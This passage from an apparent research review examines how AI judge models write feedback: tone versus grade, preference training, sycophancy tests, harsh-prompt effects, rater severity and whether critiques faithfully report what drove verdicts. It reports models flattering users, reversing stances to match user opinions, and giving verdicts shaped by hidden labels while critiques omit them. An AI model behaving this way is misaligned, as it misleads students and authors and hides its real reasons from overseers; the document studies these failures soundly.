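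The sample was small, and two investigators had rewritten phrases typical of language models to disguise the reviews' origin, which may have evened out the tone. The journal's decisions are also an imperfect measure of quality, since all 40 manuscripts were eventually published, including the 20 it had rejected.

Other models rarely recommend rejection. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compared first recommendations on 300 ophthalmology manuscripts. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. An author therefore can't rely on the verdict, or on a tone that matches it, as a warning.

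Human baselines are also becoming less reliable. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were almost entirely AI-generated, even though the conference forbids this. Their average score was 4.43, compared with 4.13 for human reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez took their human scores from the same conference, so their "human" averages probably include some scores from language models. Older collections, such as the one Buljan and colleagues used, don't have this problem.

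### Why an accurate score can come with a flat tone

Scores are useful only if they differ between good and bad work, but comments can be useful even when their wording barely changes. Suppose a question asks for five steps. One student names only the first and gets 2 out of 10, with the comment "You correctly name the first step. To improve, add the other four." Another names the first four and gets 8, with the comment "You correctly name the first four steps. To improve, add the last one." Both scores are reasonable and both comments are accurate. VADER gives the two comments the same sentiment score because they differ only in words it doesn't rate.

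Many of the comments in Zhao and colleagues' study probably follow this pattern of some praise, a missing point and a suggestion. The difference in quality lies in how much is missing, which a reader who knows the subject can see at once but a sentiment tool can't measure.

Teachers may even want comments of this kind. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* presents a rubric for feedback on short programming answers with five criteria: acknowledge what is correct, identify a flaw if there is one, give guidance the student can act on, avoid revealing the answer, and use a conversational tone. None requires a harsher tone for a worse answer, so friendly feedback on a failing answer can meet all five. Human raters compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 model with that of nine teaching assistants on 90 student answers, and o1 scored higher on average.

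Average tone can also barely change with quality and still contain information about it. If a model's comments scored exactly 0.30 for the worst answers and rose evenly to 0.40 for the best, tone would correlate perfectly with quality, although no student would notice the difference. Real comments vary far too much for that, but the example shows why the averages by grade that Zhao and colleagues report can't establish how well tone would predict the grade of a single answer. We would also need the correlation, or at least the spread of tone within each grade.

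### When a change in tone helps the reader

Tone is most useful to a reader who has no score and can't judge how serious the listed faults are. A first-year student may not know whether "the answer doesn't mention transactions" points to a small omission or means the answer missed the whole point of the question. A noticeably colder comment could help the student tell. An experienced programmer, or a student who can see a grade of 2 next to the comment, needs that cue much less. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the instructor's changes in tone helped students judge how serious a fault was.

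The reader also needs something to compare the comment with. The models' comments on the worst answers averaged about 0.2, below their usual 0.4, but a student who receives only one comment doesn't know what is usual and would just find it mildly friendly. Someone who reads hundreds of comments from the same model, or gets feedback from it every week, could learn to recognise the cooler ones, but would have to learn again after switching to another judge model.

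A tone that changes with the score can also mislead if the score is wrong. If a model overrates a weak proof and praises it warmly, the student has two reasons to stop working on it, so a flat tone would do less harm.

Stating the severity in words avoids most of these difficulties. A student who reads "This error invalidates the proof" or "You lose one mark out of ten for this" knows how much the fault matters, and a teacher can check either statement against the work. Both statements can appear in a friendly comment.

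## What sets the tone besides the work

When two AI-written critiques of the same essay differ in tone, the essay can't be the cause. The difference may come from the choice of model, its training, the instructions in the prompt or something the user said. Some of these also change the verdict, so experiments that keep the work fixed need to measure both tone and verdict.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit of praise

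Companies train most chat models partly on people's preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a preference model, which predicts those choices by giving each response a score, and adjust the chat model so that its responses score higher.

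Suppose two critiques are equally accurate but one is warmer, and raters choose the warmer one 56% of the time. The preference model learns to score it higher by ln(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24. If the chat model were trained only to maximise the score, it would write the warmer version every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of the warmer version by e^(0.24/β). At β = 0.1, a model that wrote the warmer version half the time before training would write it about 92% of the time afterwards.

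A preference of 56% is realistic. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better written, and used the labels to predict which response people had chosen. A single feature changed the chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features. Raters also favoured more truthful responses, so they weren't simply rewarding flattery. The analysis is better evidence that people prefer agreement than that they prefer a warm tone.

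Evidence on the effect of training is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that the tendency to adapt feedback to the user's opinion grew while Anthropic trained Claude 2 using its preference model. But the tendency was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that the preference model behind another chat model, Starling, didn't increase this tendency. This may be partly because a language model generated Starling's preference data.

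Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, more recently tested open models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. The models answered yes or no to questions about personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Telling OLMo 3.1 32B "I've settled on Luna" made it more likely to agree that Luna was the better name. The effect grew from 19 to 42 percentage points at the stage that trains directly on preferred and rejected responses. This supports the idea that preference training makes models more agreeable, though the test measured yes-or-no answers rather than the tone of written critiques.

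### Do people vote for a warmer tone?

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, provides more direct evidence about tone. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 paper by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, examined whether the answers' tone affected the votes.

They had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. They told it in the prompt to ignore the user's messages and how positive or negative the subject was, and to consider only style, word choice and emotional expression. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the winner from the two models' general strength and the features of their answers. A positive coefficient means a feature made winning more likely.

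| Tone | Coefficient, with length and formatting included | Coefficient, without them | Win rate against neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 59% |
| Neutral | -0.026 | -0.046 | |
| Negative | -0.043 | -0.052 | 36% |
| Very negative | -0.003 | 0.001 | 54% |

Voters favoured warm answers, but the raw win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone because they don't account for length, formatting or the possibility that better models also wrote more warmly. Including length and formatting in the regression reduced the coefficients for positive and very positive answers by about a third or more. The coefficient for length was 0.238, eight times the one for a very positive tone, though the two are comparable only if the features are on similar scales.

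Very negative answers did better than mildly negative ones, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me". The sample answers in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* suggest another explanation. The very negative sample correctly rejects a trick question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge as nonsense. The mildly negative one scolds the user and then gets a simple riddle wrong. If such cases are common, the negative categories partly measure whether an answer was right.

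Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that answers with a positive tone may also be better answers. To separate tone from quality, researchers could have people vote on versions of the same answer rewritten in several tones. Even so, a company that trained a model on votes like these would probably be rewarding warmth, which could be one source of the friendly comments on failing answers in Zhao and colleagues' study.

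### When the user likes or dislikes the work

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. In feedback, it means the critique depends on the user's opinion of the work. Sharma and colleagues designed the standard test for this in 2023, using GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models that companies have since replaced.

The researchers asked each model to comment on solutions to maths problems, on arguments and on poems. GPT-3.5 had written the 300 arguments, with instructions to hide a logical error in each. Each model first commented without knowing what the user thought. The researchers then repeated the request with an added sentence, such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". In other versions, the user said they had or hadn't written the work.

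GPT-4 compared each new comment with the original and chose the more positive. Feedback positivity is the share of works for which it chose the new comment. If the user's opinion had no effect, feedback positivity should be about 50%, because two comments on the same text differ slightly anyway. All five models wrote more positive feedback for users who liked or had written the text, and more negative feedback for users who disliked it.

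In one printed pair of comments, Claude 2 assessed an argument that the sun looks white from space because its light is a mixture of all visible colours. When the user liked the argument, Claude 2 called this premise "accurate according to physics". When the user disliked it, Claude 2 wrote that the argument "rests on a flawed premise" and denied that sunlight contains a true mix of visible wavelengths. The stance changed along with the tone, and the hostile comment was wrong about the physics. Feedback positivity would count this pair the same way as one in which the model only added a compliment.

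*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* later found the same pattern in Starling. Starling's comments on poems were more positive than the original in 70% of cases when the user liked the poem and in 7% when the user disliked it.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also measured positivity in feedback, which ranged across conditions from 14% to 68% for arguments and from 11% to 50% for poems. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 22 arguments and 28 poems, so differences of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance. In the same conditions, models accepted the user's framing of a personal problem 93% to 100% of the time, so a model can apparently become less flattering about a poem without becoming more willing to challenge a user's assumptions.

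For the newest models, the best evidence is indirect. Parikh tested 106 models released over about four years. Adding "right?" made GPT-3.5 Turbo 4 points more likely to agree than a neutral question did ("Is Luna the better choice?"), but it made GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less likely to agree. Claude models showed the same shift, from 7 points more likely for Claude 3 Haiku to 39 points less likely for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

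The newer models' apparent progress is limited to certain wordings. "Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" from 103 of the 106 models, and "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement in 105 of them, by 24 points on average. "I really like the argument" also states a preference plainly, so current models may still adapt their critiques to it. Repeating Sharma and colleagues' test on them would show whether they do.

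Parikh mentions that one laboratory documented a change to its training objective after a sycophancy incident with GPT-4o in April 2025, but doesn't say that this change explains the newer models' resistance. That resistance depends so heavily on wording that a laboratory could report good results on one set of questions while its models still gave in to another.

A sycophancy score can also rise when only the politeness of a reply changes. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reworded human-written replies to show that the writer had listened and to put points positively. The sycophancy test then flagged almost every reply as validating or more positive. A critic who adds "I can see why you chose this example" before an unchanged objection would probably get a higher score too.

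Flattery may also do less immediate harm than expected. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised a draft after feedback from an objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic AI. Those with the objective AI added an average of about 15 words, against 7 to 9 in the other groups, but the final drafts did not detectably differ in quality after adjusting for the quality of the first drafts. The study tested only one short revision, so it is weak evidence about the effects of months of unearned praise.

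### When the prompt describes the student

Feedback can change even when the user expresses no opinion. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o, comment on the same 600 eighth-grade essays several times. The prompts differed only in a sentence about the student, such as "The student has a learning disability designation" or "The student is White".

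The models tended to give more praise and less substantive criticism when the prompt mentioned a disability, English-learner status or certain racial and ethnic backgrounds. Earlier research found a similar tendency in teachers. First names that suggested a student's race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

Tan and colleagues compared which words became more common under each description. They didn't give the critiques sentiment scores or ask for grades, so the size of the change in tone and its effect on verdicts are unknown. Every description came with the same essays, so differences between essays can't explain the change. A teacher comparing two students' feedback would usually be looking at different essays, and could mistake a gentler response to one student's description for a better opinion of that student's essay.

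### Telling a judge to be harsh

Asking for harsh feedback often lowers the score as well as changing the wording. Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a small test at the University of Idaho in which GPT-OSS 120B rated explanations by four models on nine criteria, using five-point scales. The original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, but most of the ratings were close to 5. After Overton added three reminders to be a harsh critic, average ratings fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points.

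The drop varied by criterion and model. Relevance stayed at 5.00 for three of the four models and fell to 4.99 for the other. The coherence rating for GPT-OSS's own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63. GPT-OSS's average over all nine criteria went from nearly tied for first place to last. Overton found that the harsh prompt spread the ratings out more, which would be useful if the lower ratings went to worse explanations. The test had no independent measure of quality, so it can't show whether they did.

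Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, ran a much larger test and could compare the results with human ratings. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 review 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 under ten different prompts. These are the results for three styles of review and for a prompt that added the conference's advice to be selective:

| Prompt | Average rating minus human average, on a 10-point scale | Rank correlation with human ratings |
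|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1.33 | 0.42 |
| Constructive | +1.30 | 0.39 |
| Critical | +0.75 | 0.40 |
| Selective | +0.20 | 0.39 |

Asking for a critical review lowered the average rating by more than half a point, while asking for a constructive one hardly changed it. Neither prompt changed the correlation with human ratings much, so the critical prompt made the model harsher without making it better at ranking papers. The selective prompt gave an instruction about the verdict itself, telling the model to choose the lower rating when undecided.

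Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, separated the two kinds of instruction most clearly. They had models mark a 35-point computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had also marked each exam and differed by 2.61 points on average. The researchers then added three sentences to the prompt, instructing the model to be a "HARSH" teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and to give no partial credit for code that didn't run correctly.

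With this addition, 14 of 17 models with downloadable weights were off by at least 8 points on average, and three gave almost every student zero. The main problem was the rules about withholding credit, not the word "harsh". In three models the researchers examined more closely, the "harsh" sentence alone changed the average error by less than 2 points. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" and keeping the other two sentences left one model, Mistral Small, with an average error of 25 points.

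Some critiques didn't match the lowered score. Habibullah and colleagues checked two sets of results by hand and found that 20% of the submissions with a score of zero in one set, and 43% in the other, had a critique that listed partial credit. A student who read only the critique would have expected some points. Premise 2 fails here because an instruction changed the score without changing the explanation to match.

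Stronger commercial models were more stable, though also more severe. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. On a second exam, the same sentences made seven of the 17 downloadable models more accurate, because they had been marking too generously. A prompt that corrects a judge's leniency in one course can therefore make that judge far too strict in another.

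Instructions have less effect when the answer is plainly right or wrong. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judge models a reference answer and asked them whether another answer was correct. Across six personas, including a strict and a lenient one, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts varied by only 0.08 percentage points. The personas affected weaker models more. The lenient persona reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, and the strict one reduced Phi-4-mini's from 87.6% to 75.7% when that model reasoned at length.

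Accuracy can hide a change in leniency, since a model can stop passing some bad answers and start failing an equal number of good ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judges, each with a different combination of model, prompt and rating scale. All were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but on one group of answers some made only lenient mistakes and others only strict ones. A longer, more detailed prompt reduced the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, so more thorough instructions alone can make a judge stricter.

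These experiments measured scores, not the tone of the critiques. To isolate the effect of a style instruction on wording, a researcher could fix the verdict and the main reasons, then ask the model to explain them once kindly and once harshly. Any difference in sentiment score would come from the instruction. To isolate its effect on the verdict, the researcher could ask only for a score under each instruction. Asking for a harsh critique and a score in the same prompt mixes the two effects.

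### Severe and lenient models

Judge models also differ in severity when given the same prompt. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most severe and most lenient models were 219 points apart, although their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. On a set of English essays, the gap between models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

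Educational researchers often separate severity from quality with the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries rated from 1 to 5 on several dimensions:

log [P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of getting a high rating on that dimension, and τ the difficulty of moving from rating c to the next one up. If a rater's severity rises by 1, the odds of the higher of two neighbouring ratings fall by a factor of about 2.7. The formula gives each rater a single severity for all summaries, so the effect can be removed.

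The same idea works for tone, but each model's tone needs its own correction, because models can differ in severity and still sound alike, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 did on the patience essays. In this invented example, two models have each critiqued the same 100 essays, and their critiques of one essay get the same sentiment score:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score for this essay | +0.30 | +0.30 |
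| Model's average for the 100 essays | +0.60 | -0.10 |
| Difference from its average | -0.30 | +0.40 |
| Standard deviation of its scores | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Difference in standard deviations | -2.0 | +1.0 |

The critique would be unusually cold from Model A and fairly warm from Model B. Dividing by the standard deviation also accounts for Model A's less varied tone. The comparison requires both models to have critiqued the same essays, or at least similar ones. If Model A had received better essays, subtracting its average would also remove some of the difference in essay quality.

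The averages also need regular checks. Sunkavalli found that severity shifted with each of five model version changes, in one case by 133 points. Re-marking the same 20 essays after each change was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

### Which shifts can be subtracted

A biased measure can still be useful if the bias is known. If a model's critiques always score 0.3 too high, subtracting 0.3 corrects them, and a correlation computed within that model doesn't need the correction. Sunkavalli's results support this for grades. Calibrating the judges against essays with human marks removed their overall severity, and 30 to 100 such essays were enough for most of the possible improvement. Calibration didn't remove a judge's disagreements with people about particular essays.

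VADER's compound score flattens out when the sum of word ratings is large, so a constant habit of praise doesn't shift the score by a constant amount. Suppose a model adds compliments worth 4 points to the sum in every critique. If the sum was 1, the compound score rises from 0.25 to 0.79. If it was 5, the score rises only from 0.79 to 0.92. Subtracting an average therefore works better on the sums than on the compound scores.

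Topic is harder to correct for. Qin and colleagues adjusted each model's ratings so that their average and spread across all papers matched those of the human ratings. All four models still rated papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points lower than people did, and rated papers on the social effects and ethics of AI higher. A separate correction for each topic would help, but it requires enough human-rated papers on each one. If tone varies by topic in the same way, adjusting by one average per model won't correct for it either.

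A shift that depends on the user is even harder to correct for. Suppose a model's tone rises by 0.2 when users say they like their essay and falls by 0.2 when they say they don't. If the two groups are equally large, the average shift is zero even though every critique is off by 0.2. Users' opinions may also be partly right, in which case the sycophantic model's tone would correlate with quality even if the model ignored the essays and only repeated those opinions.

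With the full prompts, one could estimate the effect of each kind of remark, but users express their hopes in too many ways to list them all. It is simpler to repeat the request without the remark, as Sharma and colleagues did. The difference between the two critiques then shows how much the remark mattered for that essay, though some of the difference will be the ordinary variation between two answers to the same prompt.

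## Whether a critique reports what produced the verdict

Premise 4 is that the critique reports what produced the verdict. To test it, researchers change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the supposed date of an answer, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, they check whether the critique mentions the detail.

### Faithful, plausible and consistent

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A faithful critique from a judge model therefore gives the factors that produced the verdict. A factor helped produce the verdict if changing it alone would change the verdict or make it less likely. A critique is unfaithful if it leaves out such a factor or gives a reason that didn't affect the verdict.

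Consistency is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a consistent critique only has to fit its verdict in content and tone. Suppose a judge model gives an essay a 2 purely because the essay is short. "The argument is thin and lacks evidence" fits the score and will convince anyone who agrees that the argument is thin, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't mention the length. "The essay has only 150 words" is faithful, though a teacher may think it a poor reason for a 2.

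People can't tell whether a critique is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who knew how the model reached its output wouldn't need the explanation, so human ratings of explanations measure how plausible they seem. They also advise against using correct answers as the standard, because a faithful explanation of a wrong verdict should contain the bad reasoning behind it.

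Another model may be no better at resisting a convincing text. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), attaching a plausible explanation to wrong answers lowered the rate at which 14 judge models rejected them by about 13 percentage points on average. Judges accepted answers they had called "definitely incorrect" 36% to 39% of the time once the explanation was added, compared with 10% for an empty explanation. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was attached.

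An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between models, tasks and individual inputs.

### Labels that change the verdict

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on judge models. Six judge models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt added an invented label for each text, for example a sentence saying that one came from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

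They report two measures. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of critiques that explicitly mention the label. The verdict shift rate is supposed to be the share of verdicts that change after the swap, but the published figures are differences between two selection rates. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version with two judge models, gives the raw numbers. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72% of pairs when it had the 2025 label and in 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, and more did if some changed in the opposite direction.

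None of GPT-4o's 200 critiques (100 pairs, each in two label orders) mentioned the dates, so the true rate of such mentions is unlikely to be above about 1.5%.

Labels had a larger effect on average for the stories. These are the results for labels about the date and about whether the author was educated:

| Judge model | Date: shift in points | Date: critiques that mention it | Education: shift in points | Education: critiques that mention it |
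|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the stories depended mostly on the date, but its critiques never mentioned it. For the factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 57% of its critiques and Gemma 3 in 46%, but the dates still shifted their verdicts by 32 and 37 points, respectively.

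The 57% is hard to interpret because it covers all of Qwen3's critiques, including those for verdicts that didn't change. Qwen3 could have mentioned the dates in its critiques for every verdict they changed, or for only a few. Rates of zero don't have this problem, so they are the strongest evidence of unfaithfulness in the study.

A critique can also mention a label that made little or no difference to the verdict. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3 mentioned it in 46% of its critiques of factual answers and Gemma 3 in 25%, but their verdicts shifted by only -3 and 0 points. Gender labels had small, inconsistent effects, and no critique mentioned them.

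A faithful critique should mention a label that influenced the verdict, even if the label is a good reason to prefer an answer. Some of these labels arguably are good reasons. An answer about medicine from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. (GPT-4o favoured answers labelled "expert" over those labelled "unknown" by 18 points.) The date is a weaker reason when judging stories, which don't become less accurate with age.

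The prompt may have encouraged the judge to leave out the author's education. It asked the judge to consider "correctness and clarity" and give a brief reason, so citing the author's education would have gone against the instructions. It also asked for the choice before the reason. The omissions are no less of a problem, because many prompts for judge models have these features.

### Tone after a label swap

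In this invented example, two answers explain equally well why the sky is blue, and a judge model always picks the one with the newer date. When Response 1 has the newer date, the critique is "Response 1 is good on the physics. Response 2 is not good on the physics." After the swap, the two numbers trade places. VADER gives these scores to the sentence about each answer:

| Newer date on | Verdict | Tone toward Response 1 | Tone toward Response 2 |
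|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | Response 1 | +0.44 | -0.34 |
| Response 2 | Response 2 | -0.34 | +0.44 |

The negative words change with the label, and the winner always gets the warmer sentence. VADER measures the tone sensibly, so the correlation between tone and verdict is exactly 1. Premises 1 and 2 hold, but neither critique mentions the date, which alone determined the verdict.

A judge model that ignored the dates and compared the physics carefully could also produce a correlation of 1, so the correlation can't show whether the verdict came from the physics or the label. A better sentiment tool wouldn't help, because VADER made no mistake here.

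### Newer judges

Companies have since replaced the models in these tests, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, but newer models still respond to labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate sets of 20 one-sentence story ingredients. All the sets came from the same pool of sentences, so no model could recognise its own writing style.

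The prompt described each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had actually selected it. Compared with unlabelled sets, Claude Opus 4.7 scored sets labelled as its own 0.28 points higher, GPT-5.5 scored sets labelled as another model's 0.34 points lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed both effects. In a second experiment, with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

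In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told judge models that a text was a revision and that an earlier attempt had received a low score. The score was random. On a scale from 0 to 5, this lowered GPT-4.1's average rating by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71. The share of texts that Claude rated at 4 or above, the threshold for acceptance, fell by 22 percentage points. The researchers didn't test the score on its own, so part of the effect may come from telling the models that the text was a revision.

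The effect of an earlier verdict can be even larger. *Grounded but Not Immune*, a November 2026 study of judges that work as agents, placed a previous verdict in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges without a previous verdict, but its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 47.0% when that verdict was always wrong. About 38% of its correct verdicts became incorrect.

Chae et al. and Kapetanovic et al. analysed scores, not whether the critiques mentioned the labels. Their results show that newer judges' verdicts depend on such details, but the zero acknowledgment rates come from older models. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) searched newer models' critiques for mentions of citations when the models compared answers with and without them. On one set of questions, words about sources or citations appeared in 96.5% of GPT-5.5's critiques of pairs it had called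 a tie, and in 40.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, although the citations hadn't produced a winner in those cases. As with the ethnicity labels, a mention shows that the model took in a detail, not that the detail affected the verdict.

Some critiques mention a questionable influence. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) includes model-written peer reviews that cite the author's university. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often listed a lower-ranked university as a concern but never mentioned a higher-ranked one, so an author from a famous university could not tell from the review whether the name had helped.

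In all these tests, researchers can find only the influences they think to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates part of the search. A language model suggests factors that might matter, and a program creates inputs that differ in each factor. A statistical test then checks whether the decisions change. The program discards any factor that the tested model's written reasoning mentions. Across three decision tasks and seven models, it found the known effects of gender and race in hiring, and new effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. The last two are obvious factors to test in an essay grader.

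### Removing the stated reason

Cue tests look for missing reasons. To find out whether the stated reasons mattered, researchers can remove them and ask for a new verdict.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient and gave its reasons, the researchers edited the medical record so that those reasons no longer applied. GPT-4.1 changed its decision in 65.0% of the valid cases, GPT-5 in 59.5%, and a specialised matching system in 48.9%.

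Suppose a model gives kidney disease as its reason for rejecting a patient, but still rejects the same patient when the record is edited to show healthy kidneys. The reason may have been true but incomplete, with a second obstacle left out, or the kidneys may never have mattered. The flip rate can't distinguish these cases, and using another language model to check the edited records could have introduced mistakes. Either way, a patient who acted on the stated reason would often get the same answer again. A student who fixes the faults listed in a critique could also get the same verdict again.

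Results vary more in legal reasoning. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested seven open models that had to justify verdicts by naming the law or precedent that applied. They named the correct one in 67% to 100% of cases. The researchers then replaced that law or precedent with an unrelated one, kept the facts the same and read the developing verdict from the models' internal states. The verdict changed in 0% to 22% of cases on one benchmark, 43% to 50% on another and 30% to 77% on two sets of court cases.

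A model can justify a legal verdict by citing the correct law, even if that law didn't lead it to the verdict. If the facts alone point strongly to one outcome, the model may reach that outcome first and find the law afterwards. Similarly, "Step 3 divides by zero" is a good reason to fail a proof, even if the model gave the low score because the handwriting was hard to transcribe. A student mainly needs the objection to be correct, but a researcher who wants to know how the model grades needs it to be the actual cause of the score.

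These flip rates also give some evidence about whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour. Anyone who took the trial matchers' reasons literally would have expected every decision to change, and would have been correct in roughly half to two-thirds of cases. Comparing these rates with those for edits to other parts of the record would show how much of that success came from the explanations.

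*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a more general test. A predictor sees a model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The explanation's value is how much it improves the guesses. For an essay grader, the related question could be how it would score the same essay with the spelling corrected. If the critique faithfully attributes lost marks to spelling, the predictor should expect a higher score.

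Better predictions still wouldn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn which outputs to trust, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Similarly, if critiques accompanying wrong verdicts happened to sound flatter, tone would help readers spot errors without explaining any verdict.

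### Reasons that follow the label

Rationalisation means giving acceptable reasons for a verdict that something else produced. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied it in *Faithful or Fabricated?* using pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words. Each summary was labelled, sometimes falsely, as the work of a language model or an older summarising program. Five small open models chose the better summary in each pair or declared a tie, and explained why.

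The researchers use a condition called cue invariance. For a work x and an irrelevant label c, it requires

P(verdict | x, c) = P(verdict | x)

so adding the label must not change the probability of any verdict. Measurable features of the explanation must also stay the same on average. A judge can meet both conditions and still explain itself badly, so cue invariance is necessary for a reliable critique but doesn't guarantee one.

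With an ordinary prompt, the judges almost never declared a tie, even though the summaries in each pair were equivalent. Their critiques therefore almost always had to justify a preference that had little basis in the texts. When the researchers gave false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Some of these verdicts may have changed only because the judges were asked again. Repeating the request with the same labels would have tested this.

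Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text. Depending on the model, 30% to 55% of the explanations then used language that fitted the padding, such as praise for detail. This kind of rationalisation matters most for tone, because the praise sounds like an assessment of content even though the padding adds nothing new.

Their other evidence about wording is weaker. When the verdict stayed the same, they scored how closely explanations matched the labels, on a scale where 0.5 means no lean. The highest score was about 0.43, which isn't evidence that the labels shifted explanations toward them unless explanations without labels scored even lower. They also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. It is hard to believe that most explanations nearly reversed when the verdict hadn't changed. In the padding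 test, the same measure gave only 0.14 to 0.18 with the ordinary prompt.

The study's proposed remedy separates the evidence from the verdict. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. With this method, the judges correctly declared ties for 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs, and revealing the true labels changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts.

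The result is promising, but the ties explain part of it, because a judge that calls almost every pair a tie has few preferences that a label could change. It is unknown whether the notes would be as effective for texts that clearly differ in quality, and the study gives no confidence intervals.

### When the critique comes first

A critique can influence the verdict only if it is written first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that critiques written first do have an influence. Thirteen judge models compared pairs of answers to 650 questions and saw each pair in both orders. A stable judge should prefer the same answer each time. The original prompt required a detailed explanation before the verdict, and the researchers then removed that step.

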